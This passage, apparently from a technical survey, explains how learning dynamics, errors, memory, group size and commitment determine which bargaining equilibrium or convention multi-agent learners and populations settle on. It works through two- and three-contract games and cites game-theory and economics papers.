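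The weakest point of contract 0 is therefore 29% and that of contract 1 is 25%, so contract 0 is slightly harder to dislodge. It is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, since 5 × 60 = 300 is more than 12 × 20 = 240. These products are the Nash products from the previous section, because an agent that deviates alone gets nothing. With only two contracts and a zero payoff for mismatches, risk dominance and the Nash rule select the same contract.

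### How payoff scale changes the outcome

Like the Nash rule, risk dominance does not depend on units. The learning process itself can depend on them. Let x be the probability that the row agent names contract 0, and y the probability that the column agent does. Replicator dynamics, a standard model of gradual learning, gives these rates of change:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17y − 12)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(80x − 20)

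The last bracket in each line is the agent's expected payoff from contract 0 minus its expected payoff from contract 1. At x = y = 0.5 it is −3.5 for the row agent and +20 for the column agent, so the row agent moves towards contract 1 and the column agent moves towards contract 0 almost six times as fast. By the time y reaches 71%, x has fallen only from 50% to about 48%. Contract 0 is now the better choice for the row agent too, so x starts to rise and both agents settle on contract 0.

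If we divide the column agent's payoffs by 20, the contracts pay (5, 3) and (12, 1). The column agent's preferences stay the same, and contract 0 is still risk-dominant. But at fifty-fifty the pressure on the column agent is only 1, against 3.5 on the row agent. The row agent therefore shifts faster, and x falls to 25% while y is still about 54%. Once x drops below 25%, the column agent also does better with contract 1, and the agents settle on it. In the original units, the column agent gets 20 instead of 60.

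The whole boundary between the basins can be calculated. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) describes it exactly for two-action coordination games, using a quantity that stays constant as the agents learn. For the two contracts this quantity is

20 ln x + 60 ln(1 − x) − 12 ln y − 5 ln(1 − y)

and the boundary runs through the starting points that lead to the mixed equilibrium at x = 25%, y = 71%. Contract 0's basin covers about 65% of the square with the original payoffs, and about 43% after the division by 20. From an even start, the outcome changes when the column agent's payoffs are divided by about 7. With three or more actions, the paper's method generally identifies only part of a basin.

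In this model, larger payoffs have the same effect as a higher learning rate, and whether faster learning helps an agent depends on the starting point. Suppose the agents begin at x = 20% and y = 78%. Initially, the row agent is better off moving towards contract 0 and the column agent towards contract 1. With its original payoffs, the column agent adapts quickly, and the agents end at contract 1. With its payoffs divided by 20, it adapts slowly, so the row agent switches first and the agents end at contract 0, which the column agent prefers. Biologists call a similar advantage of slow adaptation the Red King effect.

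The first movements of a learning process are therefore a poor guide to where it will end. *Agentic Markets* (2025) reports a similar result for gradient-based learners in the Battle of the Sexes, another game in which two agents prefer different equilibria. From some starting points outside an equilibrium's basin of attraction, the learners move closer to that equilibrium at first but do not settle there.

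Deep-learning systems often normalise rewards or gradients, which weakens the effect of payoff scale. The designer's choice of learning rates then matters more.

### Stochastic stability

Basins explain the outcome when agents learn smoothly from a given start. If agents also make random errors, they will occasionally leave any equilibrium, and over a very long time the starting point stops mattering. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the process spends there does not shrink to zero as the error rate approaches zero.

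One finds the stochastically stable equilibrium by counting the errors needed to leave each equilibrium. If each error has probability ε, an escape that takes three errors has a probability of roughly ε³, which becomes negligible next to the probability of a two-error escape as ε shrinks. When there are two equilibria, the process therefore spends nearly all its time at the one that takes more errors to leave, but when there are more, the calculation has to compare whole networks of transitions between them.

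In large populations where every error is equally likely, leaving contract 0 in the two-contract game takes errors by 29% of column agents, while leaving contract 1 takes errors by 25% of row agents. Contract 0 is therefore stochastically stable. But this result assumes that agents make errors that greatly reduce their payoffs as often as errors that reduce them only slightly.

### Log-linear learning

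In log-linear learning, agents are less likely to make errors that lose them more payoff. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. The probability that it picks an action with payoff r is proportional to ε^(−r), where ε is a small positive number. An action whose payoff is Δ below the best is then about ε^Δ times as likely as the best one, so an equilibrium is harder to leave when agents must give up more payoff to leave it.

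In the two-agent, two-contract game, the easiest way to leave contract 0 is for the row agent to name 1 and lose 5. The column agent then does best by following. The easiest way to leave contract 1 is for the row agent to name 0 and lose 12. Log-linear learning therefore selects contract 1, although contract 0 is risk-dominant. The maximin rule also selects contract 1. If the column agent's payoffs are divided by 20, the smallest loss from leaving becomes 3 for contract 0 and 1 for contract 1, so log-linear learning selects contract 0 instead.

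Large payoffs helped the column agent when it learned gradually from an even start, because they made it change its strategy quickly. Under log-linear learning, the same large payoffs hurt it, because an agent with a lot to lose rarely deviates and the long-run outcome depends on the agent that deviates most easily.

Training may also end before the system reaches its long-run behavior. With ε = 0.1, a row agent deviates in about one of every 100,000 revisions at contract 0, and in about one of every trillion at contract 1. A system that trains for fewer revisions than this will probably stay near the first equilibrium it reaches.

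Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended these results from single games to stochastic games, in which actions also affect what situation the agents face next. As in correlated Q-learning, the algorithm treats estimates of future reward as the payoffs of a small game, but it then applies a known learning rule to that game instead of computing an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues proved that the long-run selection of the rule carries over:

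| Learning rule | What it selects | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | The policy with the highest potential | The game is a Markov potential game |
| Mood-based rule | The largest sum of payoffs, whether or not it is an equilibrium | Interdependence |
| Equilibrium-restricted rule | The equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs | Interdependence, and at least one equilibrium without randomisation |

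A potential is a single score for joint actions that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Games that give all agents identical rewards have a potential, but the two-contract game does not, so its result under log-linear learning has to be calculated directly from the payoff agents give up in moving between contracts. Interdependence means, roughly, that every group of agents is affected by what the rest do. In the mood-based rule, agents are content or discontent, as in the algorithm of Borowski and colleagues. The paper calls the second and third results "Pareto-optimal", but both concern the largest sum of payoffs, a stricter condition. Contract 1 is also Pareto-optimal in the usual sense, but these rules would select contract 0 because its total is larger.

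Zhang and colleagues tested the theory in a two-stage stag hunt, where both agents must choose stag twice to earn 3.75 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. Over 100 trials of 10,000 updates, play concentrated on hare under log-linear learning and on stag under the mood-based rule.

The guarantees require agents to observe one another's actions and store a value for every joint action, whereas ordinary independent learners need only values for their own actions. The assumptions must also hold in every situation at every stage, and the theorems do not cover how long the selection takes.

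Four processes therefore give different answers for the same two contracts:

| Process | Column agent's payoffs are 60 and 20 | Column agent's payoffs are 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely errors in large populations | Contract 0 | Contract 0 |
| Gradual learning from an even start | Contract 0 | Contract 1 |
| Log-linear learning | Contract 1 | Contract 0 |
| Mood-based rule | Contract 0 | Contract 1 |

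### Exploration by dissatisfied agents

Designers can also make agents explore less when they expect higher payoffs. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies agents that hold beliefs about how the others behave and respond almost optimally to those beliefs. After each round of play, an agent may test its belief against what it observed. It draws a new belief at random if the current one fails, and with probability ξ^f(V) even if the current one passes. Here ξ is a small number, V is the long-run payoff the agent expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses, so the probability falls as V rises.

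Wang and Wu prove that as ξ goes to zero, the agents spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria that maximise the smallest f(V) of any agent. The agent with the smallest f(V) is most likely to disrupt the current outcome, so the outcomes that last are those that make its f(V) as large as possible. If all agents use the same f, this is a maximin rule, and it selects contract 1 in the two-contract game.

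If the functions differ, the selection can favour the agent that is harder to satisfy. Suppose the column agent's designer makes it explore as if its payoffs were a twentieth of their real size. The smallest values are then 3 under contract 0 and 1 under contract 1, so the agents settle on contract 0, and the column agent gets 60 instead of 20. This advantage comes from the designer's control over the learning rule and doesn't require greater skill or a better outside option. The row agent's designer can cancel it by also dividing by 20, which returns the agents to contract 1.

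A maximin outcome among the agents may also be bad for everyone else. Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough of the past and observe one another accurately enough, suitable learning parameters ensure that the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit any firm earns in the competitive equilibrium. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits, although no firm's algorithm is designed to maximize joint profit. Longer memory never lowers the smallest value f(V) that the process selects. The buyers have no agent in the game, so their losses do not affect which equilibrium the process selects.

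### Exploration by a third agent

Sometimes the division between two agents depends on a third agent that has no stake in it. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, study agents that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the agent's estimate of the action's reward and T is the agent's exploration rate. An agent with a high T chooses nearly at random, while one with a T near zero almost always chooses the action with the highest Q.

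In one of their games, three agents stand in a line between two fixed players, and each agent chooses heads or tails. An agent gains 1 if it matches the next player and loses 1 otherwise. It also gains 1 if it differs from the previous player and loses 1 otherwise. The first fixed player always shows heads, and the last always shows tails. In equilibrium, the two outer agents play tails. The middle agent then gets 0 whatever it does, but if it plays heads with probability h, the first agent gets 2 − 2h on average and the third gets 2h. At h = 0.5 they get 1 each, and at h = 0.9 the first gets 0.2 and the third gets 1.8.

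Without exploration, the middle agent can settle on any value of h, so the split of payoffs between its neighbours is arbitrary. Leonardos and colleagues simulated agents that explored and then gradually stopped. When the middle agent explored enough, it ended close to h = 0.5, averaged over 50 runs, and its neighbours got nearly equal payoffs.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that if every agent keeps exploring, learning converges to one outcome from any starting point that gives every action some probability. The theorem applies to networks of competitive games in which a weighted sum of all payoffs is always zero. It does not establish which equilibrium the agents approach as exploration fades, and the fair split was found only in simulations. Learning may also fail to settle on one outcome if only some agents explore. In a seven-agent version where only the first three explored, the final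 strategies of agents four and six varied between runs.

The fairness also depends on how the designer lists the actions. An indifferent agent that explores gives every action the same probability. If the middle agent had two actions for heads and one for tails, it would play heads two thirds of the time, and the outer agents would get 0.67 and 1.33.

The theorem also does not apply to bargaining problems, where the total payoff is not fixed. In the two-contract game, the same learning equations lead to contract 0 if both agents start with equally high exploration rates and reduce them slowly together. Dividing the column agent's payoffs by 20 changes the outcome to contract 1. High exploration keeps both agents choosing each contract about half the time at first, so this procedure selects the same contracts as gradual learning from an even start.

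### Deep reinforcement learning

These results mostly concern small games whose basins researchers can map. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks choose the actions, and their starting points have too many dimensions to map. The agents also may not reach the usual kind of equilibrium. In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) argue that standard decentralised algorithms should not generally be expected to find Markov perfect equilibria, in which every agent's policy is optimal from every situation, because computing them is too hard. They prove that two standard kinds of algorithm approach a weaker condition, related to coarse correlated equilibrium, which describes the agents' behaviour over the whole of training rather than their final policies.

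Shcherbinin and colleagues tested neural networks as well as their small games. Each agent trained its own network with IPPO, a widely used method for independent learners. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, where neither agent can finish a dish alone, the final return averaged 3.1 over 25 runs, but more than half of those runs scored zero. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents ended up defecting. They also tested learners that take account of how their partners learn. These did better in the small games, but their higher average in Overcooked came mainly from a single run that scored 117.

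As in the small games, independent learners often miss the cooperative outcome. The tests are weak evidence about who gains, because they measured whether agents coordinated, not how agents with conflicting preferences divided a surplus. The effects of payoff scale and learning speed in the two-contract game are therefore still predictions for deep reinforcement learning. A direct test would train the same agents on the same bargaining problem, change only one agent's reward scale or learning rate, and compare the resulting divisions.

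## Conventions in populations with unequal memory, size and stakes

The learners in the previous section mostly dealt with the same partners. An agent may instead deal with a stream of strangers, and judge what each will accept from what others in the same role accepted before. If nearly everyone follows the same terms as a result, those terms are a convention, an equilibrium that a population keeps playing because each member expects the others to. Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled how conventions form and collapse, mostly with crop shares, wages and property rules in mind. The agents in these models follow simple rules and nobody negotiates on behalf of a group, but the models still yield definite predictions about which group ends up with more.

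### Young's bargaining model

The economist H. Peyton Young set out the general method in *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and applied it to the division of a surplus in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). The bargaining model has two large populations, which could be landlords and tenants. Each round has the same steps:

1. Chance draws one agent from each population.
2. Each agent takes a random sample from a shared record of recent rounds and looks at what the other side demanded in them.
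3. Each demands the share that would have earned it most, on average, against the demands in its sample.
4. If the two demands add up to no more than the whole surplus, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.
5. The new round enters the record and the oldest one drops out.

Occasionally an agent makes an error and demands something else.

If tenants demanded 30% and landlords 70% in every round on record, every sample shows the same demands, and each side's best reply is to repeat its own. The same is true of any other division that uses up the surplus, so every such division is a convention. As long as each sample covers less than half of the record, agents who make no errors always end up in one of these conventions.

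Errors determine which conventions last. Suppose demands move in steps of 5 points, every agent samples 40 rounds, and the convention is 30 for tenants and 70 for landlords. If a few landlords demand 75 by mistake, a tenant who demands 30 gets nothing from them, while one who demands 25 is sure to get 25. The tenant does better on average by conceding once errors make up more than 5/30 of the sample, which takes seven errors. A landlord who sees tenants demanding 35 would give up only 5 of 70 points by conceding, so the threshold is 5/70 of the sample, which takes three errors to exceed. The convention therefore tends to shift in the tenants' favour. At an even split, each side holds out until it has seen four errors.

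In general, if tenants get a share x, landlords get 1 − x, the step is δ, and the samples contain k₁ and k₂ rounds, tenants concede after about k₁δ/x errors and landlords after about k₂δ/(1 − x). A convention is only as durable as the side that concedes more easily. The hardest one to dislodge makes the two numbers equal, which gives

x = k₁/(k₁ + k₂).

This division also maximises x^k₁ (1 − x)^k₂. With equal samples, it is the outcome of the Nash rule, because an agent concedes when the step is small relative to what it already has, and the Nash product also depends on proportional changes. The same argument applies to risk-averse agents if utilities replace shares. The stochastically stable convention lies close to this division, although no agent calculates the product or knows how much the other side values its own payoffs.

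### What a longer memory is worth

If landlords sample 80 rounds and tenants still sample 40, landlords at an even split concede only after seeing eight errors, while tenants concede after four. The long-run convention moves to about one third for tenants and two thirds for landlords, where each side concedes after six. The selection therefore favours the side with the longer memory. Landlords gain because a few errors make up a smaller share of what they see, so they are slower to concede, not because they learn more about the tenants' needs or limits.

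The size of this advantage depends on which divisions are available. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario (2024), in *Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits*, allow only an even split and two uneven ones that mirror each other. They prove that the long-run convention is the even split when the smaller share in the uneven splits is below a threshold, and favours the side with the larger samples when that share is above it. Under their formulas, the threshold for risk-neutral agents is the larger of 1 − k₂/(2k₁) and 29.3%, where k₁ is the smaller sample size and k₂ the larger.

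With samples of 40 and 48, for example, the threshold is 40%. If the uneven splits are 45/55, agents who get 50 concede to 45 once demands for 55 make up a tenth of their sample of 40, which takes four errors. Undoing the uneven convention takes five errors, because the agents who get 55 must see demands for 50 in 9.1% of their sample of 48. The uneven convention is harder to leave. If the uneven splits are 10/90, an agent with 10 has little to lose, so it demands 50 once a fifth of its sample suggests that this might work. Leaving the even split for 10/90 takes far more errors, so the even split lasts.

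As a result, making the available splits fairer can make the outcome less fair. A short list of splits also limits how much a side can gain from having more memory. With many possible divisions, a side that samples ten times as much as the other gets about 91%, but with only three, no difference in memory can sustain a convention that leaves the other side less than 29.3%. Bilancini and colleagues found a similar pattern numerically when they started from a fine grid of divisions and removed those closest to the even split. The convention first became more unequal, then jumped to 50/50.

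In the long run, an advantage in single meetings can even hurt the side that has it. *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994) changes one feature of Young's model. When two demands leave part of the surplus unclaimed, each agent also receives a fixed fraction of the remainder. The fraction is larger for the population with more "perseverance", which gives that side the advantage in any meeting that leaves a remainder.

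However, the more persevering side also loses less by conceding. An agent that lowers its demand by 5 and recovers 80% of what is left over loses only 1 if the concession was unnecessary. It therefore concedes after fewer errors, and the convention drifts in the other side's favor. Agastya shows that if the two sides have equal samples and recover fractions θ₁ and θ₂, the long-run division is close to a Nash solution with weights 1 − θ₁ and 1 − θ₂. If risk-neutral agents recover 80% and 10%, the weights are 0.2 and 0.9, so the more persevering side gets about 18%.

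### The three contracts in large populations

In Young's bargaining model, asking for too little is always safe. In the three-contract game, any mismatch gives both agents nothing, so different errors matter. Suppose two equally large populations play that game, and each agent names the contract that has the highest payoff against last round's choices. If every error is equally likely, the populations leave a contract most easily when the side that would lose from the change makes errors, because the other side then does better by switching to a contract it prefers. Naidu and colleagues compare this with a process in which agents deviate only towards contracts they would prefer. The table gives the share of a population that must deviate at the same time to move both populations from one contract to another.

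| Change of contract | Every error equally likely | Only those who would gain deviate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 29% of column agents | 75% of row agents |
| 0 to 2 | 12% of column agents | 98% of row agents |
| 1 to 0 | 25% of row agents | 71% of column agents |
| 1 to 2 | 25% of column agents | 95% of row agents |
| 2 to 0 | 1.6% of row agents | 88% of column agents |
| 2 to 1 | 4.8% of row agents | 75% of column agents |

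For example, when everyone names contract 2, each column agent gets 1. A column agent switches to contract 0, where a match gives it 60, once more than 1/61 of row agents name 0 by mistake.

To find which of three conventions prevails in the long run, one adds up the shares needed to reach each convention from both of the others, using the combination of steps that gives the smallest sum. The convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

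| Contract | Total when every error is equally likely | Total when only those who would gain deviate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.69 |

Random errors select contract 1, the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice, while deliberate deviations select contract 0, the Nash choice. The row agents get 12 in one case and 5 in the other.

The result for random errors reverses the one in the previous section, where contract 0 was slightly harder to dislodge than contract 1. The difference comes from contract 2, because row agents leave contract 0 for its payoff of 36 after errors by only 12% of column agents. Contract 2 then collapses almost at once, usually back to contract 0 but sometimes to contract 1, which is harder to leave. The path from contract 0 to contract 1 that needs the fewest errors therefore goes through contract 2, for a total of 0.122 + 0.048 = 0.17. An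 option that neither population keeps for long can thus determine which convention prevails, just as an extreme option could under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, gives a more general reason why moderate terms do well under random errors. In one example, spouses must agree on who controls property. A sole owner gets 5 and the other spouse gets 1, while joint ownership gives each of them 3. Errors by a sixth of one group can upset sole ownership, but upsetting joint ownership takes errors by three eighths, because neither spouse is dissatisfied enough to respond to fewer errors. Young proves that if payoffs are scaled so that each group's best outcome is worth 1, the selected norm approximately maximises the payoff of the worse-off group, as contract 1 does in the three-contract game.

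Naidu and colleagues doubt that random errors describe real conflicts over terms. If change came from such errors, a contract that favours tenants would take hold only because landlords offered it by accident. Strikes and lockouts fit deliberate deviation better, since they are refusals to deal on terms that give the other side most of the gain. But change is much harder under deliberate deviation, where each step in the second column of the first table needs at least 71% of a population to act at the same time. In large populations, the first contract to be established may therefore last for as long as anyone observes it.

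### How the type of error changes the winner

Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, also distinguish deviations that are all equally likely from logit errors, which are less likely the more payoff the agent loses by making them, as in log-linear learning. Combining this distinction with the earlier one gives four processes, and each selects a different bargaining solution when there are many possible contracts and two large populations of equal size.

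The numbers in the table are for an example with two groups, A and B. A can get at most 110 and B at most 100, and any point on the straight line between these extremes is a possible contract.

| | Agents may deviate in any direction | Agents deviate only to demand more |
|---|---|---|
| All deviations equally likely | Kalai-Smorodinsky: A gets 55, B gets 50 | Nash: A gets 55, B gets 50 |
| Costly deviations rarer | "Logit" solution: A gets 47.1, B gets 57.1 | Egalitarian: both get 52.4 |

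The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions coincide here only because the line is straight.

The egalitarian result does not require any agent to care about equality. When agents deviate only to demand slightly more, about half of a population must deviate to upset any convention, whoever it benefits. But the amount a deviating agent gives up varies, and it is smaller for the poorer side. The convention that lasts longest is therefore the one at which the poorer side has the most to lose. As with the egalitarian rule itself, the outcome depends on the units in which each side's payoffs enter its decisions.

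Under the logit solution, raising a group's largest possible payoff can lower what it gets in the long run. If A's largest possible payoff were 100, like B's, each group would get 50. Raising it to 110 lowers A's long-run payoff to 47.1. At a convention that is good for A, members of B sometimes demand nothing by mistake, which offers A its maximum. The larger that maximum is, the fewer such errors it takes for A's members to abandon the convention.

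Hwang and colleagues also studied how people deviate from best replies. They recruited 100 students in Hong Kong for five sessions, each with two groups of ten who played 200 rounds of a five-contract game. Participants saw their own payoffs and the other group's past choices, but not the other group's payoffs. More than 90% of choices were best replies. In 844 of the 1,012 other choices, participants demanded more than they would have with a best reply. They deviated more often when the best reply had a low payoff.

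The evidence for deliberate deviation comes mostly from participants who were doing badly. In one group, when the best reply was a poorly paid contract, 94% of deviations were upward, compared with the 75% expected if people had deviated at random. When the best reply was a well-paid contract, 30% of deviations were upward, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 25% expected by chance.

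From this pattern, Hwang and colleagues infer that the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run convention of the four. The sessions were too short to test this. Three ended at the Nash contract, one at the egalitarian contract, and one at a contract that both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and logit solutions select. All three pilot sessions in which participants could see the other side's payoffs settled on the egalitarian contract within a few rounds. Those participants may have been following an existing norm of equality, since the groups had no time to evolve one.

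### Why the larger group can lose

When change depends on deliberate deviation, a small group has an advantage. Suppose each member deviates in 10% of rounds, independently of the others. At least half of a group of 10 will deviate in about one round in 600, compared with about one in 140,000 for a group of 20. Naidu and colleagues show that the long-run contract therefore moves towards the one the smaller group prefers, and that a group also gains if its members deviate more often.

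The effect is large in the three-contract game. If we multiply each share in the second column of the transition table by the size of the population that must deviate, the totals change as follows for a column population of 100:

| Row population | Selected contract | Row agent gets | Column agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| 90 | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| 75 | 2 | 36 | 1 |

Shrinking the row population by a quarter moves its members from their worst contract to their best. When errors are random, however, being small is a disadvantage, because a group's errors help the other side. In that case, the row population keeps contract 1 until it falls below about 56% of the column population's size, and then the selection moves to contract 0.

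*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) uses this mechanism to explain why conventions that disadvantage a large group can last for generations without support from formal institutions, even when they waste resources. In the model, agents deviate independently, and a large group is less likely to have enough members deviate at the same time. The explanation does not rely on free-riding, in which members of a large group leave the effort to others.

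Suppose an equal contract pays 10 to each side, and an unequal one pays 4 to the poor and 12 to the rich. The unequal contract pays less in total (16 rather than 20) and is not risk-dominant, since 4 × 12 is less than 10 × 10. To upset the unequal contract, 55% of the poor (12/22) must insist on the equal one at the same time. To upset the equal contract, 71% of the rich (10/14) must insist on the unequal one. The equal contract therefore lasts longer when the two groups are the same size, but the unequal one lasts longer once the poor outnumber the rich by more than 31%.

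Suppose only those who would gain from a change deviate. Upsetting an unequal contract then takes more than half of the poor, because the rich prefer it to the equal one. Upsetting the equal contract takes at most all of the rich. So if there are at least twice as many poor as rich, any such unequal contract is harder to upset than the equal one and prevails in the long run, however little it pays the poor.

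The result requires deviations to be mostly deliberate. In Hwang, Naidu and Bowles's (2017) working-paper version of the model, agents deviate towards their own group's preferred contract with probability ε and towards the other contract with probability ε^ι, where a larger ι means more deliberate deviation. In the example above, the unequal contract wins only if ι is greater than 2.5. So if agents deviate in their group's favour 1% of the time, they must deviate against its interest less than a thousandth as often.

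The simple version also assumes that anyone can meet anyone in the other group, which makes changes of convention extremely rare in a large population. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles therefore extend the model to networks, where the unequal convention can still persist if the poor deal mostly locally while the rich deal more widely. In the 2024 article, they apply this to employers and workers and find that workers' deviations do not displace an unequal wage convention.

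### Inequality between identical groups

Groups can end up with unequal shares even if they differ only in a visible label, or tag, and not in memory, size or the contracts on offer. Suppose first that agents from a single population meet in pairs to divide 100, and each can demand 25, 50 or 75. Without tags, nothing distinguishes the two agents in a pair, so they cannot follow a convention such as "one takes 75 and the other takes 25". Bilancini and colleagues, citing earlier work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, report that gradual learning in this kind of game can lead either to everyone demanding half or to some agents demanding a lot and others a little. In this example, the second outcome has two thirds of the agents demanding 75 and one third demanding 25. Two agents who demand 75 often meet and get nothing, and everyone averages 25.

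If each agent has a red or blue tag that has no effect on what anyone can do or earn, agents that keep track of how each colour behaves can treat red partners differently from blue ones. "Reds take 75 and blues take 25" can then become a convention for mixed pairs. It avoids the clashes, and blues average no less than they would in the outcome with two kinds of demand. But reds always get the larger share, and a blue agent gains nothing by demanding more on its own. Bilancini and colleagues cite simulations by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and H. Peyton Young in which classes formed in this way around an observable trait that had no bearing on the payoffs.

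A small calculation shows how often inequality can arise from chance alone. Suppose one colour starts with a random mix of the three demands towards the other, with every mix equally likely. The other colour adapts fully to this mix, and then the first colour adapts in turn. The outcome depends on how unequal the uneven splits are:

| Possible demands | Group that adapts first gets less | Even split | Group that adapts first gets more | Its average share |
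|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 90 | 3% | 53% | 43% | 66% |
| 25, 50, 75 | 22% | 50% | 28% | 51% |
| 40, 50, 60 | 62% | 30% | 8% | 45% |

If a coin flip decides which colour adapts first, neither colour has an advantage beforehand, but an unequal convention still emerges in 47% to 70% of cases.

In Young's model, rare errors would eventually undo this, because the even split is stochastically stable when both groups have the same sample size, whatever the uneven splits are. But the change can take an extremely long time. With demands of 25, 50 and 75 and samples of 40, the privileged group starts to concede only when one of its agents finds at least 14 demands for 50 in its sample. If the other group errs 1% of the time, the chance that a given 40 rounds contain that many errors is at most about two in a billion billion.

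Which convention a population reaches also depends on who learns from whom. Bilancini and colleagues cite a study in which agents who bargained with their neighbours and copied the most successful one almost always reached the even split.

### When slow adaptation helps

The table above also covers the case where one group always adapts faster than the other. The faster group does worse on average when the demands are 40, 50 and 60 (the Red King effect from the previous section) and better when they are 10, 50 and 90 (the Red Queen effect).

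Which group gains depends on how attractive the smallest demand is. The fast group has to respond to the slow group's behaviour before that behaviour has settled. If the smallest demand is 40, the fast group often chooses it because it is nearly as good as half and carries no risk. The slow group then learns that it can safely demand 60. If the smallest demand is 10, playing safe is worth so little that the fast group does better by demanding 50, or 90 when enough of the slow group is asking for very little. The slow group later has to accept what is left. In this calculation, the advantage shifts from the fast group to the slow one when the smallest demand rises above about 27.

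A group can adapt faster simply because it is smaller. If a tenth of a population is blue and agents meet at random, a blue agent meets reds in nine meetings out of ten, while a red agent meets blues in one out of ten. Blues therefore get nine times as much practice with the other colour and adapt to it sooner, even if every agent learns in the same way. Two studies cited by Bilancini and colleagues, one by Justin Bruner and one by Cailin O'Connor and Bruner, found that minorities are disadvantaged in such models. The calculation above gives the same result when the smallest demand is fairly large, though the table is based on a more extreme difference in speed than ninefold.

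Being small therefore helps a group in models where its members change the convention by deviating together, because a small group more often has enough members deviating at once. But it can hurt a group in models where members only respond to what they observe, because they settle for a safe share before the majority has learned to offer them more.

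## Gains from committing first or anticipating another agent's learning

In some of the population models above, a group gained by adapting slowly, because the other group settled on a response to its behaviour. A single agent can seek the same kind of gain deliberately, either by committing to one strategy and waiting for the other agent to adapt, or by varying its play to steer what the other agent learns.

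### Commitment in the three-contract game

In the Stackelberg outcome, one party commits to a strategy first and the other responds optimally. If the row agent commits to naming contract 2, the column agent's best reply is to name it too, and the payoffs are 36 for the row agent and 1 for the column agent. If the column agent commits to contract 0 instead, the row agent's best reply is to name that contract, and the payoffs are 5 and 60. The committed agent gets 97% of the total in the first case and 92% in the second.

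The selection therefore favours whichever agent can commit, even if it has no better outside option and is no better at reasoning. Skill may even hurt the other agent, since the sooner it finds its best reply, the sooner it gives in.

Commitment works only if the other agent finds out about it, whether from an announcement, the committed agent's code or repeated play, and is willing to adapt. If both agents commit to their favourite contracts, they never match and both get nothing, so their conflict over which contract to choose becomes a conflict over who commits.

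### Committing against a no-regret learner

A no-regret learner is an agent whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. This seems a safe standard for an agent facing unknown partners. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how well another agent, the optimiser, can do against such a learner if the optimiser knows both agents' payoffs.

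They proved that the optimiser can get an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg payoff if the game lasts long enough. The optimiser adjusts its Stackelberg strategy slightly so that the intended reply gives the learner a higher expected payoff than any other reply, by at least a fixed margin. A no-regret learner's average loss from giving other replies must shrink to zero, so the fraction of rounds in which it gives them must also shrink to zero. The proof assumes that no action of the learner is weakly dominated, that is, no mixture of its other actions always does at least as well.

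In the three-contract game no adjustment is needed, but the size of the learner's gain from matching affects how long it takes to learn to match. Suppose the column agent uses multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm in which the probability of playing an action grows exponentially with the action's past payoffs. Its step size is the usual one for 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 60. If the row agent always names contract 2, the column agent fails to match it about 2,200 times, and the row agent averages 28 rather than 36. If the roles are reversed and the column agent always names contract 0, the row agent fails to match it about 270 times, and the column agent averages 58. The column agent learns more slowly because it gains only 1 by matching contract 2, which is small compared with the payoff range used to set the step size.

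### Getting more than the Stackelberg payoff

An optimiser can sometimes do better still by changing its play over time. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well behind that of another action. Multiplicative weights and several other common algorithms are mean-based. In their example, the optimiser chooses the row and the learner chooses the column:

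| Optimiser's payoff, learner's payoff | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If the optimiser plays Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's replies gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

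If the game lasts 1,000 rounds, the optimiser can play Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. In the first half, Left's total becomes slightly positive and Middle's falls to −500, so the learner plays Left and the optimiser gets about 0. In the second half, Left's total soon drops below zero, while Middle's rises by 1 per round and only reaches zero at the end. Right's total stays at zero throughout, so the learner plays Right, and the optimiser gets 2 in most of these rounds. In a long game, the optimiser's average payoff per round approaches 1.

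The learner ends with about 0 and has almost no regret, because no single action would have done better over the whole game. But it would have gained about 500 by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Having no swap regret prevents this, because it means that for each action the learner plays, the average amount it could have gained by switching to another action in those same rounds shrinks to zero.

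Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser cannot average more than its Stackelberg payoff against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. Each action the learner plays must be close to a best reply to the optimiser's average play over the rounds in which the learner chose that action, and the Stackelberg payoff is by definition the most the optimiser can get from any strategy paired with a best reply to it. The same cap holds against every no-regret learner if the learner has two actions, or if the two agents' payoffs always add up to the same number.

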